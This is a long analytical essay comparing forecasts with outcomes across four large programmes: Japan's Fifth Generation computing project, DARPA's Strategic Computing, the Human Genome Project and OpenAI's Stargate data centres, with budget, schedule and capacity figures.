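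According to ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, the organisers divided the project into three stages and let the research budget depend on results. There was therefore no fixed sum to compare with what they spent. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) puts the total investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

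A logic program consists of facts and rules, and the computer answers questions by working out what follows from them. Here is a small one in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language:

```
parent(ann, dan).
parent(ann, bob).
parent(bob, cara).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The facts mean that Ann is a parent of Dan and Bob, and that Bob is a parent of Cara. The rule means that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user types `grandparent(ann, Who)` to ask for Ann's grandchildren, Prolog applies the rule and searches for an answer without the programmer having to tell it how. It looks for a child of Ann and finds Dan first, but no fact gives Dan a child, so it goes back, tries Bob and finds Cara.

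Each successful match with a fact or rule counts as one logical inference, so this answer took four. A parallel inference machine has many processors that make these matches at the same time, so one could follow up Dan while another follows up Bob.

The project soon gave up part of this scheme. While visiting ICOT, the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro developed a parallel language related to Prolog that used *committed choice*. Each rule has a test, and the computer commits to the first rule whose test succeeds and never tries the others. This makes parallel programs easier to run, because no processor has to withdraw a result that others have already used. But a program that commits to one answer will never find the others unless the programmer writes the search by hand. ICOT's own language, KL1, also used committed choice. The K stood for "kernel", which suggested that the designers hoped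 to add Prolog's search back later, but KL1 kept committed choice throughout the project.

### Overtaken by workstations

By 1992 ICOT had built several parallel inference machines with about 1,000 processors in total, an operating system for them and a range of experimental programs, including one for legal reasoning and others for analysing proteins. Its overview reports that the parallel programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. A theorem prover sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors, and ICOT and Australian researchers used it to solve some open problems in algebra.

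KL1 programs ran only on ICOT's machines, which hardly anyone else had. According to Uchida's *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (1994), ICOT spent two more years, on a much smaller budget, moving its software to ordinary computers. The team wrote a program that translated KL1 into C, a language that almost every computer could run. The translated programs reached 2 million inferences per second on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on one from Digital Equipment Corporation.

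Robert Kahn, who ran computing research at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), had estimated that the logic machines of 1983 ran at about 10,000 inferences per second. By that estimate, an off-the-shelf workstation with no special hardware for logic was 200 to 370 times faster ten years later. Manufacturers could spread the cost of each new workstation chip over a large market, while ICOT was designing processors for a handful of prototypes. ICOT's largest machines still had far more processors than the parallel computers on sale, but researchers no longer needed those machines to use KL1 and had little other reason to want them.

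ICOT's leaders called the project a success, writing that it had established the basic technologies for large-scale parallel knowledge processing and that their machines were the most powerful in the world for this kind of work. MITI's own review committee rated the results highly as academic work but judged them too far from market needs for companies to commercialise within a few years. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* gives a similarly mixed verdict, crediting the project with valuable expertise in parallel computing and a significant line of research on programming languages. Shapiro continues that research, and *GLP* (2026) presents a new concurrent logic language for AI.

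John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had predicted this outcome quite accurately in a magazine review, which Haddad (1984) passed on to an online discussion group in *fifth generation*. McCarthy expected the parallel logic machines to succeed because building them was straightforward engineering. He doubted that the project could shift computing towards the intelligent use of knowledge within ten years, since that required scientific discoveries, which nobody can schedule. When he visited ICOT, he asked who was working on common-sense reasoning and was told that no one was.

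### The American plan and its dates

The main account of the American programme is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the history but later withdrew its support. Roland and Shiman never got full access to the agency's records, but they interviewed many of the people involved.

Kahn proposed the programme in 1982. He thought that chip design, parallel computers and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and he asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years. He didn't want to say in advance exactly what the research would produce. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought that Congress would pay only for specific military products with dates attached. The final plan of October 1983 included both Kahn's pyramid of technologies and Cooper's timelines, and it promised one application to each of the armed services.

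| Application | Promised in 1983 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous land vehicle (army) | Scout 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h | Averaged 14 km/h on a road in 1987; cancelled in 1988 |
| Pilot's associate (air force) | A computer assistant for navigation, flight systems and tactics | Some useful components; cancelled |
| Battle management (navy) | Software that predicts events at sea, generates options and drafts plans | Two working systems for planning and analysis |

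All three relied on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions by applying rules that people have written. The land vehicle also needed a vision system, which the planners estimated would require 10 to 100 billion instructions per second. Ordinary machines ran 30 to 40 million, so the project needed a computer 250 to 3,300 times faster that could fit in the vehicle.

Clint Kelly, who ran the Strategic Computing vehicle project, asked vision specialists what was realistic, found their answers too cautious and, by his own account, "sort of added twenty percent to them." The researchers objected, and Kelly settled for a schedule that was easier than he wanted but still too hard in their view.

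The vehicle then met its early targets. In May 1985 it followed about a kilometre of road in just under 18 minutes, slower than walking pace. In November 1987 it averaged 14 km/h, against a target of 10, and steered around plastic dustbins. A review panel visited the next day, and on its advice DARPA dropped the remaining milestones. DARPA cancelled the project the following April.

The demonstrations had hidden how little general ability the vehicle had. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and the glitter of pebbles in low sunlight confused its vision, and the team needed different road-following programs for different conditions. Preparing for each demonstration left little time to test new methods, and Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the project "too much demo-driven." The vehicle was also supposed to use the results of vision research, but two of the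 research groups didn't get their contracts until August 1985, three months after its first demonstration.

Battle management did better, partly because the navy wanted it and tested it at its Pacific headquarters. By 1987 one of the systems could do a readiness analysis in 90 minutes, down from the 15 hours it had taken the staff.

The results also contradicted expectations about which technologies were ready. Roland and Shiman judge that expert systems and vision, which had looked the most promising, disappointed most, while speech recognition and language understanding met or exceeded their goals. This may slightly overstate the success of speech recognition. In an early draft of the plan, Kahn aimed for a system with a 10,000-word vocabulary that could understand any speaker, but by 1989 the best speaker-independent system the historians describe recognised 1,000 words with 94% accuracy.

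Computing speed rose quickly but also fell short of its target. Kahn had promised a trillion operations per second in signal processing by 1990. In May 1991, a record-setting parallel computer that Intel had developed for DARPA reached 8.6 billion calculations per second, though the two measures aren't quite the same.

### Was it the money?

DARPA spent $1,000,417,775.68 on Strategic Computing, but more slowly than planned. The original plan called for $95 million in 1985 and $150 million a year after that. The programme received about $68 million in 1985, $104 million in 1986, $102 million in 1987 and $132 million in 1988, its best-funded year. That was about three-quarters of the amount planned for those four years.

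The programme failed in AI, mainly because it lacked a method that worked, though some insiders blame the budget cuts. The planners wanted expert systems that would work in any field, but the designers never managed to combine the necessary techniques in one general program. More money might have paid for more attempts, but the AI budget fell only about 8% in 1986 and rose the next year. The cuts did damage the programme, since several projects never got the parallel computers they were expecting. But they fell hardest on the computer-design work, which lost more than a third of its 1986 budget and still produced the programme's most visible success, usable machines with large numbers of processors.

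In another case of goal substitution, DARPA was by the late 1980s replacing machine intelligence with raw computing speed for large scientific problems. Hardly anyone noticed when Strategic Computing formally ended in June 1993.

### The case for an indirect payoff

Defenders of the programme point to its by-products. The most famous is DART, a planning tool that helped the army move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf in 1990 and reportedly saved enough to justify everything DARPA had spent on AI under Strategic Computing. The programme also supported Mach, an operating system that had spread to at least 150 sites by 1990. It helped sustain MOSIS, a service that let university researchers have their own chip designs manufactured, though Kahn had started it several years earlier.

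Roland and Shiman accept much of this. They think the programme probably spent its money as well as any government research programme, but that it delivered components, not the connected system it had promised. *ARPA and SCI*, an essay on their book, suggests that it may have been too early for many of the goals.

I find the indirect-payoff argument persuasive as a defence of the spending.

DART doesn't make the forecasts right, though. It wasn't one of the three applications in the 1983 plan, so nobody could have predicted it from the announcement. Spending a billion dollars across dozens of capable laboratories will probably produce something useful, and people will remember the successes afterwards.

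### Rivals reading each other's announcements

The Japanese project alarmed other countries long before it had built anything. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a leading developer of expert systems, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, a book urging the United States to respond. The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race* reports their view that the United States was two to three years ahead in the necessary technology, and quotes their warning that "we are squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day." Taken literally, that meant Japan would catch up by about 1986. Roland and Shiman conclude that the American lead in AI and software engineering instead grew over the following decade. Some supporters of Strategic Computing admitted that the Japanese had already been on the wrong path before the United States responded.

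Britain sent a delegation of officials, academics and business people to Japan in October 1981, and its Alvey programme of computing research ran from 1984 to 1990. The European Community set up ESPRIT, its own information technology programme, and Sweden founded a computer science institute in 1985 in response to ICOT. The Japanese project that European governments were reacting to had itself drawn on a European idea, the Prolog language, which came from researchers in Marseille and London.

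Kahn's drafts show that he used foreign threats to persuade the people who controlled the money. In 1982 he justified the size of his budget by pointing to Japan, and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field." By May 1983 the stated threat was the Soviet Union instead, although the three main areas of research were the same.

But Kahn had made his own judgement that the field was ready for rapid progress, and he didn't copy Japan's reliance on logic programming. So governments did consider the technology when they chose what to fund, though rivalry strongly influenced the size and timing of their programmes. The later announcements are therefore weak evidence for a forecaster. If the American, British and European programmes were mainly reactions to Japan's, all four together should have moved a forecast of machine intelligence little further than Japan's did alone.

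McCarthy also disliked the race because he thought new ideas mattered more in AI than systematic work on existing ones. He wanted governments to fund the best proposals that researchers brought to them.

### What later progress rested on

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Their developers adjust billions of numbers until the network's output fits a huge collection of examples, much of it text from the web, whereas the builders of expert systems wrote down rules. This process runs on thousands of chips descended from those that draw graphics in video games. Today's data-centre programmes mostly scale up a method that already works, but the programmes of the 1980s had to choose a method in advance, and neither Japan nor the United States focused mainly on neural networks.

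Strategic Computing came closest to funding what modern AI relies on. Roland and Shiman write that it "discounted" neural networks, though a revival of interest in them influenced the programme in the late 1980s. Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicles, which began as a side project to the army's vehicle, did use them. One drove at up to 62 miles per hour on a motorway, but a later military robotics programme paid for it. DARPA's support for parallel computers helped persuade sceptics that large numbers of processors could work together, as they must to train a modern neural network. Its speech researchers tested their systems on the same recordings at annual meetings, much as AI developers now compare models on shared benchmarks.

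Bowen points out in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee developed the web with almost no financial support while Strategic Computing was spending heavily on AI, and wonders what would have happened if the programme had backed networking instead. Kahn had made his name in computer networks and saw them as central to his plan, but the manager responsible for networking kept it out of the programme, and it didn't join until the late 1980s.

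## The Human Genome Project: the milestone met, the medicine late

The Human Genome Project was an international research programme, led by the United States, that worked out the order of the roughly 3 billion chemical letters, or bases, in human DNA. It ran from October 1990 to April 2003 and finished two years early, whereas ITER and NIF slipped by a decade or more. Its leaders also predicted medical advances by specific dates, and those predictions were much less reliable than the project's schedule.

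### A date and a budget that held

The earliest cost estimates were far too low. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, trace them to a 1985 workshop whose participants expected the project to cost about $100 million. Later workshops raised the figure to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In 1988 a National Academy of Sciences panel proposed $200 million a year for 15 years, a total of $3 billion, or about $1 per letter of the genome.

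The panel's estimate was good. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which led the American work, puts US spending at about $2.7 billion over 13 years. *Economic Impact of the Human Genome Project* (2011), by the Ohio research institute Battelle, puts federal spending at $3.8 billion. Part of the difference is inflation, since NHGRI's figure is in 1991 prices, and the project came in under budget only after adjusting for it. Sequencing the human genome took a fairly small share of the money. The draft cost about $300 million worldwide and finishing it another $150 million, while much of the rest paid for maps, better machines, other species' genomes and research on ethics.

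The planners first set 2005 as the date for the full sequence, then moved it forward to 2003 in the autumn of 1998. In a lecture titled *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, NHGRI's director also promised a working draft of at least 90% by spring 2000 (Collins, 1999). President Clinton announced the draft on 26 June 2000. At the announcement, Collins said that the draft was ahead of schedule and that the teams had sequenced 85% of the DNA they had mapped (White House, *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England*, 2000). The draft was slightly late and slightly incomplete by the newest target, but far ahead of the original plan.

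The sequence declared finished in 2003 covered more than 95% of the genome at 99.99% accuracy. The missing parts were mostly long repeats. Sequencing machines at the time read DNA in fragments of about 500 letters, and software joined the fragments that overlapped. If the same pattern repeated for thousands of letters, a fragment from the middle could belong almost anywhere in it. Researchers closed these gaps once machines could read many thousands of letters at a time, and published a gapless sequence in 2022 (without the Y chromosome, which followed in 2023). The 2003 version was good enough for nearly everything the planners wanted to do with it, so it seems too harsh to call the project 17 years late, even though the 1990 plan called for a "complete" sequence by 2005.

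### Why the sequence could be scheduled

Collins, McKusick and Jegalian, in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, admit that in 1990 there was very little reason to be confident of finishing the sequence by 2005. The machines of the time could not have done the job. But the goal was to sequence a known number of DNA letters, so engineers could calculate how much work it needed.

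Each fragment, or read, contained errors in about 1% of its letters. To correct them and cover the whole genome, laboratories had to read each letter about six times on average. That comes to 18 billion letters, or 36 million reads of 500 letters each. If the reads land at random, the chance that all of them miss a given letter is e^(−6), or about 0.25%. Anyone who knew the price of a read and how many reads the laboratories could do in a day could work out what the sequencing would cost and when it would finish.

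The project also used a known method throughout. Frederick Sanger had developed it in the late 1970s, and the project mainly improved its automation. The teams practised first on yeast, whose genome has 12 million letters, and then on a roundworm with about 100 million, whose genome they completed in late 1998. The human genome was 30 times larger again, but reading it required more machines but no new method. By June 2000 the public laboratories were reading 1,000 letters a second, fast enough to cover the genome six times in seven months.

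Celera Genomics, a company led by Craig Venter, gave forecasters another reason for confidence. At a briefing after the announcement (*White House Press Briefing*, 2000), Collins explained how the two efforts differed. The public laboratories cut the genome into pieces of about 150,000 letters, mapped where each piece belonged and then sequenced it. Celera skipped the mapping, read fragments from the whole genome at once and used a supercomputer to put them in order. It began in September 1999 and announced its first assembly nine months later.

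Two teams with different methods were unlikely to fail together, although they used the same sequencing machine. The company that made the machine had put more than $1 billion of its own into developing it and into Celera. Collins and colleagues also credit Celera with spurring the public effort. In 1990, a forecaster could reasonably have given the project even odds of meeting the 2005 date. By the end of 1998, the forecast could reasonably have risen above 90%, almost entirely because of finished genomes and falling costs.

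### The price of a genome

NHGRI has tracked the cost of sequencing since 2001. It calculates the cost of a human genome by multiplying the cost of a million letters of raw sequence by the number of millions of letters required. In September 2001 a million letters cost $5,292, and covering the genome six times required 18,000 million letters, for a total of $95.3 million.

| Date | Cost per genome | Average time for the cost to halve since the previous row |
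| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2001 | $95.3 million | |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2011 | $7,743 | 5 months |
| May 2022 | $562 | 34 months |

The cost of sequencing a genome began to fall steeply when NHGRI's centres switched to "next-generation" machines, which read millions of short fragments in parallel. If the cost had halved every two years, as computing costs roughly do under Moore's law, it would still have been about $74,000 in 2022.

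Forecasters who extended the cost trend would have predicted the $1,000 genome too late or too early, depending on when they made the forecast. A genome cost about $50 million in 2003, and halving every 20 months would have brought it to $1,000 in about 2029. NHGRI's figure first fell below $1,000 in November 2019. In *Has the revolution arrived?*, written during the steep drop, Collins (2010) expected a genome to cost less than $1,000 within three to five years, but it took nine.

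Most of the fall in sequencing cost appears to be due to later work, not the project itself. The cost fell 13-fold with the project's own method and almost 13,000-fold after the switch to new machines built by companies such as 454 and Solexa (later part of Illumina). In 2004, a year after the project ended, NHGRI awarded the first grants in its programme to bring the price down to $1,000, according to NHGRI's *The Road to the $1000 Genome* (2010).

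The later work still depended on the project. The new machines produced reads of 75 to 150 letters, which are hard to assemble from scratch but fairly easy to match against an existing genome. Since 2008, NHGRI has assumed in its cost figure that such a reference is available. It has also assumed 30 passes over the genome instead of six, and it leaves out the cost of interpreting the result. The project therefore made cheap sequencing more useful, but officials in 1990 had no sound basis for predicting a $562 genome.

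### The patient of 2010

In his 1999 lecture, Collins imagined a visit to a doctor in 2010. John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol, gives a cheek swab and takes 15 genetic tests, all for illnesses that doctors know how to prevent. His risk is 2.5 times normal for coronary artery disease, four times for colon cancer and six times for lung cancer. Drugs matched to his genes bring his heart risk back to normal, and his lung cancer risk persuades him to stop smoking.

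Collins called John's case hypothetical and had invented some of the genes in the results, but his lecture presented it as what ordinary care would look like in a specific year. At the June 2000 briefing he added two more forecasts, one for 10 years ahead and one for 15 to 20. Clinton said that genome science would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases", but gave no date. Venter said there was at least the potential to cut cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes". Within the hour a reporter asked when the breakthroughs would come, and Venter answered much more cautiously that the diseases people care about most might take longer.

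| Forecast | Due | Outcome by 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| John's tests and tailored prevention in ordinary care (1999) | 2010 | Missed |
| People can learn their genetic risk of common illnesses (2000) | 2010 | Met, but the predictions were weak |
| A complete transformation of drug treatment (2000) | 2015–2020 | Partly met in cancer, missed in most other fields |
| Every tumour gets a molecular fingerprint that guides treatment (Collins and colleagues) | 2020 | Missed; routine for some cancers |

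In 2010 Collins judged that his predictions had all come true, with caveats. He was using a milder list from an old slide, which included only predictive tests for a dozen conditions and some way to reduce the risk of several of them. In the same article he conceded that the project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals". He told Big Think, correctly, that nobody who understood the science could have promised to overturn medicine within a year or two, but his own forecasts had allowed ten years.

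The forecasts failed mainly because common diseases turned out to involve far more genes than researchers had assumed. Collins and colleagues expected five to ten genes for diabetes, perhaps more. Researchers have since linked hundreds of places in the genome to type 2 diabetes, each with a small effect. John's fourfold risk gave him a 23% chance of colon cancer, so an average person's chance was about 6%. A variant that raises the risk by a fifth would increase the average person's chance from 6% to about 7%, which would hardly change what a doctor did.

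In the lecture itself, Collins advised more research before anyone screened the population for hereditary haemochromatosis, a disorder in which iron builds up in the body. The disease seemed an ideal case for testing because one mutation causes most cases and regular blood removal treats it, but many people with the mutation never fall ill. If prediction was this hard for a disease with one main mutation, it was likely to be harder for heart disease.

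Progress on single-gene diseases was much better. Finding the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989 had taken years and about $50 million, but by 2010 Collins thought a good graduate student could do it in a few days. Doctors can now diagnose thousands of rare disorders from a patient's DNA. Treatments took longer. US regulators approved the first gene therapy for an inherited disease, a form of blindness, in 2017, and the first treatment based on CRISPR gene editing, for sickle cell disease, in 2023. Biologists had known the cause of sickle cell disease since the 1950s, but the treatment switches off a different gene, BCL11A, whose role they found by comparing many people's genomes, so the project deserves part of the credit.

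Genetic prediction of common diseases is still behind the schedule Collins forecast. Researchers can now combine the small effects of thousands of variants into a polygenic risk score. These scores identify some people at several times the average risk of heart disease, but few health systems use them routinely. Cancer still kills more than 600,000 Americans a year.

### What one success can prove

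At a meeting in 2011, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste proposed recording every spike from every neuron in a brain circuit, the idea that became the Brain Activity Map. In *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative*, Yuste (2017) recalls that others there called it impossible, too expensive or likely to produce more data than they could handle. George Church, a geneticist who had helped pioneer the genome project, replied that critics had said the same about that project and that it had finished early.

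Church was right that the genome project's critics had been wrong. But critics also call projects impossible when they really are, as neuroscientists did with the Human Brain Project's simulation. If people call nearly every ambitious project impossible, hearing it is little evidence either way, so a forecaster has to look at the critics' reasons.

Even if most flagship projects fail, at least one is likely to become a famous success. Suppose that governments launch ten and each has an independent 20% chance of reaching its goal. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Supporters of the successful project will then be the ones invited to speak about the next one.

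The comparison is more useful when the new project shares the features that made the genome project predictable. In Scientific American's *What's Wrong with the Brain Activity Map Proposal*, the neuroscientist Partha Mitra argued that successful big science projects have clear and technically feasible goals, as the genome project did, and that measuring every spike was not a coherent goal. Church had a better argument than the one about critics. In the Kavli Foundation's *The Brain Activity Map Project*, he said that genetics in the 1980s had been "over-ripe" because it was ignoring advances in computing, and that neuroscience was now ignoring nanotechnology and synthetic biology. He was identifying what was holding the field back, and his claim fits what followed, since the BRAIN Initiative delivered tools much more reliably than understanding.

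The analogy with the Human Genome Project has limits even for projects with countable goals. *What connectomics can learn from genomics* (Chen and Flint, 2021) discusses a proposal to map every connection in a mouse's brain, which would produce about a million terabytes of data. Every mouse brain is wired differently, so a finished map would describe only one mouse, whereas one reference genome serves the whole human species.

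### The $141 return

Supporters of the brain project also pointed to the genome project's economic returns. Battelle had calculated that every federal dollar spent on the genome project generated $141 for the US economy. President Obama cited the figure in his State of the Union address of February 2013, as Morrow notes in *The Payoff of Big Science*, and announced the brain initiative in the same speech. The Kavli Foundation, which had backed the proposal, wrote that the genome project had returned up to 200 times its cost and that the new project was likely to bring a similar benefit.

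Battelle counted the employees of genomics companies, added federal research spending, and used a model of how money passes between firms and households. Direct activity from 1988 to 2010 came to $265 billion, and the model tripled this to $796 billion. Battelle then divided that total by the project's federal cost, $5.6 billion in 2010 prices.

The economist Bruce Weinberg, in Drake's *What is the Human Genome Worth?*, objected that Battelle had counted the salaries of the people who sequenced the genome as a benefit when they were a cost. Battelle had also stopped counting the project's costs in 2003 while counting benefits until 2010. Including the later federal spending raises the cost to $12.8 billion and cuts the ratio of benefits to costs to about 62. Even that ratio counts the whole industry as a benefit of the project, which assumes that nobody would have started a genomics company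 without it. The foundation of Life Technologies, a company with an interest in the industry's reputation, had supported Battelle's study.

By a narrower measure in the same report, the government roughly broke even, with direct federal taxes from genomics exceeding federal spending on the project and its successors by $166 million. That is a respectable result for basic research, but far below the return on the hypothetical investment fund in ITIF's *Investing in Innovation Pays Off*, where a family's $1,000 grows to $140,000.

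In *The Human Genome Project Is Responsbile for Eleventy Gajillion Dollars* (2013), a blog post that defended Battelle on other points, Mike the Mad Biologist argued that the gains should be weighed against NIH spending that produced no such gains. Forecasters need that comparison because a government deciding whether to fund another flagship project doesn't know in advance whether it will produce similar gains.

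In June 2013 Battelle updated its study to include later spending and reported $66 for each dollar. Levitan (2015), in *Obama Juices the Genome Numbers*, pointed out that Obama was still using the $140 figure in January 2015, when he announced the Precision Medicine Initiative, a new programme to match treatments to patients' genes.

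## Stargate and the data-centre commitments: announced against built

Stargate is a programme to build data centres in the United States for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025 with President Trump, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a new company would invest $500 billion over four years and begin deploying $100 billion immediately. Even after adjusting for inflation, the planned total is dozens of times what the United States spent on the Human Genome Project.

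Outsiders can check the first three of the five steps unusually well for data centres, because they can photograph the sites and count the equipment. Those checks don't show whether the compute then delivers the promised benefit.

Builders state the size of a data centre in gigawatts (GW) of electricity. One gigawatt would supply roughly 750,000 to a million American homes. Some companies quote only the power that the servers and network equipment draw, known as IT power, while others quote the total for the site, including cooling and lighting. At Abilene in Texas, the first Stargate site, the total is about 1.4 times the IT power, so the same campus can be reported as either 0.8 GW or 1.2 GW.

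### What counted as Stargate

OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (July 2025) described the January commitment as $500 billion for 10 GW over four years. It presented Stargate as OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform" rather than a new company, and included partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. According to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*, the joint venture announced in January had reportedly signed no contracts, and Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank. Once Stargate was redefined as a platform, almost any data centre that served OpenAI could count towards the total.

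Work on the Abilene site also began before the announcement. Builders started clearing the land in May 2024, and Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data-centre projects, dates the first building's shell to December 2024. A forecaster who had already included Abilene's 1.2 GW and then added Stargate's 10 GW would have counted the 1.2 GW twice.

In September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five more Stargate sites. Fortune's *OpenAI Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) described the launch event in Abilene as a media spectacle to counter critics. OpenAI (2025) announced that Stargate was "ahead of schedule" to secure the full $500 billion and 10 GW by the end of that year. This schedule was for signing agreements, whereas the January promise was to invest the money over four years. Stargate had nearly 7 GW of planned capacity that week, including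 CoreWeave projects and a possible 600-megawatt (MW) expansion at Abilene, but at most one building was running, with a total power of about 0.15 GW.

A later site in Michigan took the planned capacity above 8 GW and the planned investment above $450 billion, according to Reuters. Signing agreements early is progress, since nobody can build without them, but the companies could be ahead on contracts while behind on construction.

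OpenAI had intended to expand Stargate's Abilene site to 2.1 GW, but in March 2026 it dropped the expansion and said it would put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took the adjoining 0.9 GW site. Globaia (2026), which republishes data from the research group Epoch AI, lists two Microsoft buildings there, due in September and November 2027. Stargate lost 0.9 GW, but this made little difference to forecasts of the country's total compute, since the main change was the tenant. By August, OpenAI was shifting its strategy from Stargate towards leasing cloud capacity, according to the trade site Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* (2026).

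### From satellite images to gigawatts

Most independent figures for Stargate come from Epoch AI. Its researchers find a site through news reports and permits, then buy satellite images that show when builders cleared the land, finished the roofs and installed the cooling equipment. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling units usually stand outside the building or on its roof, where an analyst can count them. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, a statistical model fitted to hundreds of commercial cooling products then estimates how much heat each unit can remove, from details such as the number and size of its fans. Two formulas turn this into power:

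- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total power = IT power × peak overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak overhead is normally 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. Permits provide a check, because air-quality filings list the backup generators and building filings give a completion date.

The researchers then estimate the number of chips from the power figures, or use the company's own number if it has disclosed one. Each Abilene building holds about 50,400 Nvidia chips, each capable of about 5 × 10¹⁵ simple (8-bit) operations a second. An H100 can do 1.979 × 10¹⁵, so one building is equivalent to about 127,000 H100s (50,400 × 5 / 1.979). For buildings due in 2028, Epoch AI has to guess which chips the owner will install, so the compute figures are much less certain than the power figures.

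Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW.

It is harder to tell from overhead images when a finished building starts operating. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on 17 April, counted 0.6 GW running at Abilene, out of more than 9 GW planned at seven sites. A few days later an Oracle post implied that only 200 MW of IT power was operating, and Epoch AI halved its figure to 0.3 GW. The third and fourth buildings had looked complete in March but weren't yet fully running. Epoch AI now dates their full operation to late May, but that may be too early, because Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reported in June that they were still not online.

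### The count in November 2026

In the newest figures, only one site has any capacity running. The table gives IT power in megawatts, from Epoch AI's pages on the sites, including *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* and *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*.

| Site | Running | Planned | Expected completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abilene, Texas | 824 | 824 | November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 0 | 1,400 | November 2028 |
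| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 0 | 1,750 | End of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 0 | 857 | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 0 | 902 | End of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 0 | 988 | End of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | 0 | Under 300 (total power) | Unknown |

Oracle has confirmed 618 of the 824 MW at Abilene. On 10 September it told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, but it gave no date for the other two. Based on how long the earlier buildings took, Epoch AI estimates that the last two started running in early November.

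If that is right, Stargate has about 1.2 GW of total power, or 12% of the 10 GW, after 22 of the 48 months. That doesn't prove it is late, because large sites deliver most of their capacity near the end. Five sites have completion dates in the last eight weeks of 2028, before the four years run out in January 2029. Three of those dates include about an extra year that Epoch AI allowed for delays, so some sites could finish earlier. But the seven sites add up to only 9.3 to 9.6 GW of total power, so the programme needs more capacity to reach 10 GW even if they all finish on time.

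The spending is harder to assess. Epoch AI's cost estimates for the six large sites total about $255 billion, roughly half the headline $500 billion. Its model assumes $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. That may be too low for these sites. The model allows $12 billion per gigawatt for everything except computing equipment, but the head of Crusoe, the company building Abilene, put its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including their gas plants but not chips. Industry executives have told Reuters that a gigawatt can cost about $50 billion in all, which would match the headline. Alternatively, the $500 billion may include more than construction. Over $300 billion of it appears to be the five-year agreement between Oracle and OpenAI, which may cover rent and operating costs as well as buildings.

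Epoch AI values the buildings and equipment running at Abilene at $31.2 billion. The partners have also spent money on unfinished sites, but 22 months after they said they would deploy $100 billion "immediately", working capacity accounts for less than a third of that sum.

### Dates for single sites

OpenAI gave its most aggressive dates for the two sites it was developing with SoftBank. In September 2025 it announced that Milam County and Lordstown could together grow to 1.5 GW within 18 months, by March 2027, and that Lordstown was on track to operate in 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* puts full operation at the end of 2028, 21 months after OpenAI's date. It bases this on large sites typically taking two to two and a half years from land clearing to 1 GW, which would mean about January 2028, and then adds most of a year because delays are more likely than early finishes. A fairer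 estimate of the slip at Milam is therefore 10 to 21 months. OpenAI's schedule was possible, since the fastest sites have taken about a year, but it depended on Milam being among them.

Lordstown has probably missed its date. In April 2026 satellite images showed some cleared land but no large data centre under construction, and the site is mainly a factory for AI servers. The town has since banned future data centres.

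The first building at the Shackelford County site is two to eight months behind schedule. Oracle (2025) scheduled its delivery for the second half of 2026, and state filings put the end of construction in February 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* gives August 2027 as the date the building is expected to be running. Comparing that date with Oracle's overstates the delay, because delivery means handing over a finished building, and installing and testing the equipment takes about six months more. In Michigan, builders started clearing land in December 2025, slightly ahead of the announced start in early 2026.

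Electric power is probably the binding constraint. A new data centre in Northern Virginia can now wait up to seven years for a grid connection, compared with two before, and the most efficient gas turbines can take just as long to arrive. The Stargate developers therefore decided to build much of their own supply. At Abilene, Crusoe bought smaller turbines derived from jet engines and brought the first phase online 12 months after the walls started going up, which Cleanview calls the fastest construction it has measured. Building permits also gave 12 months for the third and fourth buildings, but those buildings took at least two months longer. During the first winter, problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time.

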